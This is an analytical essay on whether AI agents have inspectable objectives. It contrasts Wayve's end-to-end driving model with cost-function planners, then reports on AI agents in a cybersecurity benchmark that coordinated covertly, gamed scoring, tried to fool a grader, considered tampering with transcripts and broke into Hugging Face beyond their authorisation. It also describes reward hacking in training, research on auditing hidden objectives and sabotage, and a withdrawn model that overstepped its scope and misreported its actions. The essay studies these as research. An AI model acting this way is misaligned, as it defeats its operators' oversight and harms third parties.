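Unlike Kuaishou, Wayve has outside customers. The London company, founded in 2017, licenses driving software called the AI Driver to carmakers, and by late 2026 Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis had announced plans to use it. The market argument begins with a developer like this, which has one reusable agent and several buyers. But Wayve's agent is a neural network trained end to end to turn camera images into the car's movements, and Wayve has published no objective that a carmaker could read or edit.

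### Why Wayve shares one model

Wayve wants to supply many manufacturers and fleets. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that building a separate neural network for each application would overload the company. He says Wayve therefore needs to "amortize our costs over one large intelligence" and adapt that model quickly to each customer. Kendall uses "amortize" in the accounting sense of spreading costs over customers, but the AI Driver also seems to be a case of amortized optimization.

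According to Kendall, training the base model accounts for more than 99% of the cost, time and effort, and fitting it to a customer accounts for the rest. Suppose the base model costs $200 million and each adaptation costs $2 million. Serving three carmakers then costs $206 million, while training three networks from scratch would cost $600 million. The saving comes from sharing the skills all carmakers need, such as recognizing a cyclist and predicting where she will go. It would be just as large if all three wanted their cars to drive the same way.

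Kendall's customers differ mostly in their cars, sensors and roads. He divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility (navigation, road signs and local rules), and says that safety and flow scores are almost the same in every country. Utility needs more local learning. After moving from Britain to the United States, the model needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of Wayve's best performance, but it needed less for later countries.

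Wayve (2026) reports that in 2025 it tested one model in more than 500 cities without first training it specifically for any of them, and that it had no local data for 219 of them. Kendall says Wayve had a Nissan car driving journalists around Tokyo four months after first driving there, and Stellantis had a prototype running in under two months. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest the agent is reusable across vehicles and places. There is much less evidence that customers' objectives differ in driving than in advertising.

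### How a conventional planner scores paths

In a conventional self-driving system, engineers can find the trade-offs in a part called the planner. Designs vary, but a typical planner repeats these steps several times a second.

1. It takes a description of the surroundings from the perception software, with predictions of where other road users will go.
2. It generates many candidate paths, each with a speed at every point.
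3. It discards any path that would cause a collision, break a firm rule or exceed what the car can physically do.
4. It scores the remaining paths with a cost function and starts along the cheapest.

This is close to what a refinery's predictive controller does. Take a car behind a cyclist on a city street, with a simplified cost function:

J = w_t × (seconds lost) + w_g × (metres short of a 2-metre gap) + w_a × (hardest acceleration or braking, in m/s²).

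Waiting behind the cyclist loses 12 seconds and requires gentle braking of 1 m/s². Overtaking loses 2 seconds, leaves a gap of 1.5 metres and requires an acceleration of 2 m/s². With w_t = 1, w_g = 10 and w_a = 2, the total penalty is 14 for waiting and 11 for overtaking, so the car overtakes. A carmaker that markets its cars as comfortable could raise w_a to 6. The penalty would then be 18 for waiting and 19 for overtaking, so the car would wait. The car switches from overtaking to waiting when w_a rises above 5.

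Two carmakers could share this planner, set different weights and explain their cars' choices, like the two delivery firms with their routing agent. Real cost functions have many more terms, which makes them harder to tune and read, and a planner can choose well only if perception gives it an accurate picture. In Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road*, Wayve's marketing director, Rudi Rankin, says that coded rules quickly produce a good demonstration because stopping at a red light is simple, but that they struggle when it is unclear whether to stop or go.

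### What the network replaces

Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that other companies first build a full description of the surroundings, then add a separate decision layer to find a way through. Wayve instead trains a single network that turns sensor data into driving actions. Rankin reports in *Wayve System Aims To Mimic Humans As Industry Finds New AI Uses* (The Truth About Cars) that the company trains the network to mimic human drivers, then fine-tunes it toward expert driving.

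In the simplest form of imitation, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

Σ ‖f_θ(x_i, g_i) − τ_i‖²,

where x_i is what the sensors recorded, g_i is the route and τ_i is the path a human drove. This simple version has a flaw. If half the drivers waited behind the cyclist and half overtook, the network could come closest to all of them by pulling halfway out, which none of them did. Developers can avoid this by having the network give a probability to each of several paths. If 70% of the drivers overtook, it might learn to give overtaking a probability of 70%.

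That figure reflects how much those drivers cared about time, comfort and the cyclist's safety, but it doesn't separate the three. The carmaker that wants more comfort has no w_a to raise, so it would have to train the network on calmer drivers or give it another input.

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues at Wayve trained a car by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how far it drove before the safety driver took over. In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), Hawke and colleagues, also at Wayve, trained a network on human driving and gave it a route command as an input, such as turning left at the next junction. The command could change at every junction, while how the car drove was stored in the weights. Kendall still describes the system as taking sensor input and "a goal condition" and producing a safe trajectory. A passenger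 can therefore give the car a new address without changing how it treats cyclists.

Wayve also trains world models. In LeCun's design, the robot uses a world model to compare possible actions while it is running. Kendall mainly describes using world models in training, to generate new scenes and to teach the driving model to anticipate. He credits them with behaviour such as edging forward at a blind corner until the car can see. Wayve has not published enough about its current product to show whether the car also compares predicted futures while driving. If it does, some part of the system must score those futures, and that score would be closer to an evaluated objective.

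### How a carmaker can change the driving

Carmakers want some control over driving behaviour. Kendall says they ask how a car's "driving personality" can match the brand. Wayve says it gives carmakers tools to customize the driving model for particular vehicles and brands, but it hasn't explained publicly what an engineer at Nissan or Mercedes changes with them.

Further training has the most support. Wayve lists the tools as fleet learning, data infrastructure, evaluation and simulation, which a carmaker would need to train a model on its own data and test the result. Kendall also says Wayve specializes the shared model for each customer's sensors and onboard computer. The version in the car is distilled from the larger foundation model, so each carmaker may receive its own set of weights. If those weights contain the brand's style, a carmaker that wants gentler driving has to order another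 round of training. But Kendall's remarks are mostly about fitting the model to the hardware, and changing only the style could cost a different amount.

Wayve could also offer a setting for driving style. When one of the podcast's hosts asks for an aggressive driver, Kendall says "We can do that" and explains that Wayve's data on human driving shows where helpful assertiveness turns into unhelpful aggression. A network trained on driving labelled by style could take "calm" or "assertive" as an input, and academic researchers have found that such inputs bring end-to-end models closer to human driving. Wayve has also built Lingo, a model that drives and converses, and Kendall expects passengers to ask for a faster ride in words. At the time of the interview, Lingo was too large to run on the computers in cars already on the market. Even if Wayve sells a style setting, a buyer won't be able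 to tell from the label "calm" how much room the car leaves beside a cyclist.

The remaining option is to put rules around the model, but Kendall is sceptical. He says some companies still ask for end-to-end AI with hard constraints, and that combining a rule-based system with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds" or adds cost and complexity. Still, the AI Driver doesn't run alone. Rankin describes it as working with a carmaker's existing base software, and Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package that combines it with a chip and active safety systems. A safety system such as automatic emergency braking could override the network, and its engineers could state exactly when. Such a rule limits the driving but doesn't specify the network's goals.

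Some engineers at Nissan, a Wayve customer, worry that the AI's decisions are hard to explain, which could make it difficult to establish what caused an accident and who was responsible, according to Denar.mk's *„Mercedes-Benz“ се потпира на „Wayve“ за да ги стигне кинеските конкуренти*, which relays a Financial Times report. Others at Nissan are enthusiastic. Kendall rejects the concern and points to Wayve's tools for measuring results and checking what the system can do. In the podcast, he calls it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable enough to trace an outcome to a single line of code. He suggests that engineers and regulators could instead ask a language-trained driving model to explain its actions. They would still have to test whether the explanation matched what caused the action.

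Some carmaker staff want a driver they can inspect, but Nissan signed with Wayve anyway. Testing has replaced a readable objective, and tests also need a stated standard. Wayve's head of engineering, Silvius Rus, says the company deploys only what outperforms the version already on the road, according to CoreWeave's announcement of a deal to provide computing for Wayve. To call a new version better, somebody has to decide how many seconds of delay are worth one uncomfortable manoeuvre. The formula for scoring versions is probably the nearest thing Wayve has to a stated objective, and it isn't public either.

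### Tesla and Mobileye

Tesla makes its driving software for its own cars, so it doesn't have to satisfy other carmakers. In 2021 its engineers described a planner that searched many possible manoeuvres and compared them for safety, comfort and efficiency. According to Tesla's release notes from early 2024, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single end-to-end network for city streets. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, describes Tesla's approach as the same learned, end-to-end philosophy as Wayve's. Tesla drivers can choose between speed profiles such as Chill and Hurry, so even a company that doesn't supply other carmakers has a use for a style setting. Tesla has not published what its network maximizes or how a profile affects it.

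Mobileye, an Israeli company, sells chips and driving software to many carmakers. In 2017 its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published a set of formal safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time, during which the following car might accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero. With both cars at 20 m/s, a response time of half a second, and a, b and B at 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. Raising b to 6 m/s² reduces it to about 22 metres. A carmaker or a regulator can check and argue about each of these numbers. But the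 rules only limit what the car may do, and don't determine how it should trade speed against comfort when several paths are safe. In 2024 Mobileye also announced a tool for carmakers to shape that behaviour themselves, while Mobileye supplies what all the cars have in common.

### Customers or regulators

Wayve and Mobileye both sell to several carmakers, but only Mobileye has published formal rules, so the number of customers doesn't explain the difference. Wayve's methods are also similar to Tesla's, even though Tesla has no outside carmakers to serve. Wayve and Mobileye both offer carmakers customization tools, as one would expect from varied demand, but neither the tools nor the demand for them requires a readable objective.

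Regulation explains more about Mobileye's rules. The researchers wrote them partly so that industry and regulators could agree on what counts as safe driving and who is to blame for a crash. Such agreement matters most when no human is responsible for the car. But regulators have not made every company publish such rules. In Britain, Wayve intends to win approval with evidence of how its cars drive. In *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026), Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice president of operations, says that supervised rides let the company build a safety case before it removes the drivers. The companies' histories probably matter too. Mobileye published its rules when hand-written planners were normal, whereas Wayve was founded on the bet that learning would replace them.

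Three companies are too few to settle the question, and all of them work in regulated markets. Carmakers in Europe need approval before they can sell a model. In the United States they certify their own cars, but a federal agency can order a recall. Regulation could affect the market argument in either direction. Authorities that investigate crashes give companies a reason to keep decisions explainable. Wayve found buyers without a readable objective even under that pressure, which counts against the argument. But approval also makes it harder to sell a goal that customers can change at will. If a carmaker had to repeat its safety tests after every change to w_a, it would be hard to put the edited car on the road, however easy the edit was. Swapping an objective instead of retraining would then save less, because both would need the same tests.

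### Contracts and cars in late 2026

Wayve has more agreements than products on the road.

| Customer | Agreement | Product | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | Production agreement, 2025 | Part of its ProPILOT driver assistance | From fiscal year 2027 |
| Stellantis | Technology partnership, 2026 | Hands-free supervised driving | 2028, starting in North America |
| Mercedes-Benz | Production agreement, September 2026 | Supervised driving in cities and on motorways | Within two years |
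| Uber | Robotaxi partnership | Supervised rides in London | Since September 3, 2026 |

Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, counts Mercedes as the third production deal for consumer cars in nine months, though Stellantis's own announcement says only that it plans to integrate the software. The Mercedes product is driving assistance, so the person behind the wheel remains responsible (Popa, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*). All three carmakers invested in Wayve in a February 2026 funding round that valued it at $8.6 billion, so they have a stake in its success, although Nissan had signed its production agreement before that round.

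*Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London approved a small one-year trial of up to 15 cars, each with a licensed driver. Driverless rides need a separate permit, and Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra* described them as unlikely in London before the end of 2026. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London* describes a ride in which the car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of Whitehall. The car apparently treated it as the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer around it. Uber and Wayve plan to expand to more than ten markets, including Tokyo, where they will use the Nissan Leaf.

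ClubAlfa's *Wayve conquista Mercedes* reports that Mercedes also uses driving software from Nvidia, and from Momenta for cars sold in China. Having several suppliers could eventually give Mercedes a commercial reason to want stated objectives. If it wrote down how many seconds of delay it would accept for a more comfortable ride, it could give the same figures to all three. Without such figures, Mercedes has to use example drives and tests to describe to the other suppliers a style that exists only in one supplier's weights, and then check whether their cars feel like the same brand.

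## When the written goal is not the goal pursued

Carmakers that license Wayve's driver have no published objective to compare with the car's behavior. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did have a written goal. OpenAI was running them through a cybersecurity test in July 2026, with instructions that described the task and its limits in plain English. Someone who read those instructions beforehand would not have learned that about 700 agents would break into another company's systems. The case therefore tests the last premise of the market argument, that people can inspect an objective separate from the rest of the system.

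### The assigned task

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task names a program and a flaw, and the agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only the named flaw and would fail if it got the flag another way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) compares these instructions with what the agents did. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly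 available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the named flaw. These agents began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

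Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the grader they had imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked. An engineer could not have found this aim in the prompt or the scoring program.

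### What their reasoning shows

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
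| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. Early accounts had emphasized the answers, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, also describes agents that tried to find the solutions instead of doing the task. According to METR, the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent could want records of other attempts for reasons besides copying a solution.

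The percentages are rough. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. The model that made them was one of the two in the attack, and METR could not rule out that this model had presented a misleading picture. Written reasoning can also omit the actual cause of an action. The broader finding is more secure because it rests on what the agents did as well as what they wrote. They put enormous effort into getting around a restriction that their instructions had stated clearly.

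METR found no agent that mistook the attack for an intended part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. One agent did refuse to join after recognizing the activity as malicious, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

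Even "get a passing score" does not describe every agent's goal. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing because the results might help the others. Their assigned tasks did not include this. A researcher suggested to METR that earlier training in teamwork could explain it, and the agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. If they did, the prompt was competing with goals that arrived while the agents were working and that the prompt's author never saw.

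### Why a trained network can depart from its instructions

Suppose the furniture mover bans toll roads and then asks for a route to an island reachable only by a toll bridge. A route planner that enforces the ban removes toll roads before it searches, so it reports that no route exists. A language-model agent receives the ban as a conditioning input. It may also report that there is no route, or it may send the van over the bridge and describe the route as free. Its response depends on what it learned in training about instructions it can't satisfy.

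Training can easily reward an agent for breaking its instructions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 practice tasks are accidentally impossible, and the grader checks only the final result. An agent that always follows its instructions passes 980 tasks, while one that cheats only on the impossible tasks passes up to 1,000. Both agents receive the same instructions and behave identically on 98% of the tasks, but reinforcement learning favours the one that cheats.

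OpenAI found examples of this in the training of the models behind the attack. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set a post's update time on a test website to a particular value, which the site's interface did not allow. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks but finds it hard to catch them all in such large training runs. In a later review, it found that cheating and attempts to get around the intended tools both became more common as training went on.

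In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues described a simpler version of the problem. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them to reach the wrong place. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one throughout training but differed from it afterwards, which is called goal misgeneralization.

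CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, whereas OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded the cheating itself. Better grading could have prevented some of what happened at OpenAI, but CoinRun's grading was already correct, and the researchers needed more varied levels instead. In both cases, the stated goal and the training results looked fine until circumstances changed.

A planner also goes wrong when its user leaves something out, as with the forgotten tolls, but the user can find that error by reading the formula. To find out what a network learned from its practice tasks, somebody has to test it under the right circumstances or examine its training.

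In July, the agents' behavior depended heavily on how hard the tasks were and how long the agents could reason. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A customer who tried the same model on easy tasks, with little time to reason, could have concluded that it followed instructions well.

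Wording and setup still influence such a model. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and harness. This supports the view that written instructions can steer an agent, although OpenAI tested its own models and did not report how much of the drop came from the prompt and how much from the software around it. The result also means that the task description alone is a poor guide to behaviour, since an agent may break its limits often under one setup and almost never under another.

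### Searching for a hidden objective

Before the attack, an experiment had tested how well people can discover what goal a model pursues. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to get high scores from reward models, the learned graders that score answers during training. They first trained the model on documents about supposed errors in these graders. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. They also trained it to keep this objective secret.

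Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. Most companies that buy access to a closed model are in the fourth team's position.

Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. AI auditors can repeat the game from the same starting point. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an auditing agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when a second program pooled the findings of many agents. In one run, the agent noticed that the model recommended bottled water too often and traced this to the hidden objective. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to finding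 the objective. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

To test auditors on more than one model, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour was in an adapter, which they merged with a second adapter that taught the model not to confess. The system prompt gave the model a name and a maker but did not mention the behaviour. An auditing agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

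The auditing agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary chat and in 58.0% with its best tool. With this tool, another model wrote many different opening passages, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The tool needs no access to the weights, and it did better overall than the tools that read or altered the target's internal activity. Outsiders may therefore be able to learn more than the fourth team did in 2025, if the seller lets them use a model this way.

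Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. When they had used documents describing the behaviour, the best tool found it in more than 80% of attempts. When they had used example conversations, the tool helped much less, and after the stronger form of training against confession it hardly helped at all. This should concern buyers, because companies also commonly use example conversations to tune commercial models.

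Audits can work well on models that do not hide what they are doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a secret instruction to sabotage Anthropic's work, then trained three models on its responses with the instruction removed. After this process, called prompt distillation, the finished models received no written instruction to sabotage. In one test, a saboteur asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing switched off the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed.

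A human auditor had two hours to identify the three saboteurs among five models, using about 2,100 test conversations that an auditing agent had generated for each model. He classified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was hard to spot among thousands of other results. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained these models to conceal their sabotage, and they expect subtler saboteurs to be harder to catch.

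Researchers deliberately planted the behaviours in all three experiments. A goal that develops by accident might be less consistent and harder to describe, or it might be easier to notice because nobody has trained the model to deny it. In either case, auditors need many conversations and some luck to identify the goal, while a refinery engineer can read it from a cost function.

### What buyers can reward

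A defender of the market argument can reply that buyers need agents that follow their prompts, and will pay more for reliable ones, but don't need to understand a network's weights. If competition makes an agent reliable enough, its prompt becomes a good guide to what it will do, even though the agent does not compute the prompt as a formula. Most people rely on a sat-nav for the same reason, without having seen its cost function.

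An OpenAI announcement on September 28, 2026 gives this reply some support. The company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It carried on with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had done.

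The decision probably had a commercial cost. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and it competes with Anthropic for developers as customers. A company that cared only about selling the most capable model would have had good reason to release it.

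However, OpenAI withheld the model after its own tests, and no customer had rejected it. The decision came at the end of a summer in which its agents' behaviour had drawn public criticism. Expected demand, fear of another incident and concern for safety could each have led to it, and the public accounts do not show which did. OpenAI also judged the model by how it behaved. Nothing in the accounts suggests that OpenAI could read the model's goal, and it still has to find out what caused the decline.

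Buyers also want agents that persist when a task is difficult, which can conflict with keeping them to their written goals. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it push through obstacles. The agents in ExploitGym almost never gave up, and OpenAI concluded that this persistence, valuable in ordinary work, had led them to use more forbidden methods as time went on. Customers will complain if an agent stops at every obstacle, but training it to try harder may also teach it to bypass restrictions.

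### Departures that nobody notices

Buyers can punish a seller only for the departures from the written goal that they notice. Suppose a new version of an agent is more persistent and completes 300 extra jobs a month, each worth $5 to the seller. It also oversteps its instructions 20 times a month, and each case that buyers notice costs the seller $200 in refunds and lost business. If buyers notice all 20, the seller gains $1,500 but loses $4,000, so it should withhold the new version. If they notice only five, the seller loses $1,000 and comes out $500 ahead. With these invented figures, the new version is profitable if buyers notice seven cases or fewer.

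Even the company that runs the agents has difficulty noticing when they depart from the written goal. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run on June 27, about two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to the agents and their improvised message board but advised that the run could continue. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

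An ordinary customer has fewer records than OpenAI and often relies on the agent's own account of its work. This makes GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults, exceeding its authority and describing its actions inaccurately, worse together. The inaccurate account makes anyone less likely to notice that the agent exceeded its authority, which lowers the seller's expected loss.

Automated checks do not fully solve this. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Their stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people. But when a company uses software to approve an agent's work, that software has the same role as the scorer. METR's search also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

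Sellers are more likely to detect an agent departing from its written goal if they monitor its reasoning and actions as it works. When OpenAI ran its automatic review system on some of the transcripts from July, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI already uses this system in its products but had not used it in the evaluation. Customers can learn more about what an agent is pursuing from such transcripts than from its prompt, since the agents in July often wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. But sellers have reasons to keep transcripts private. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property.
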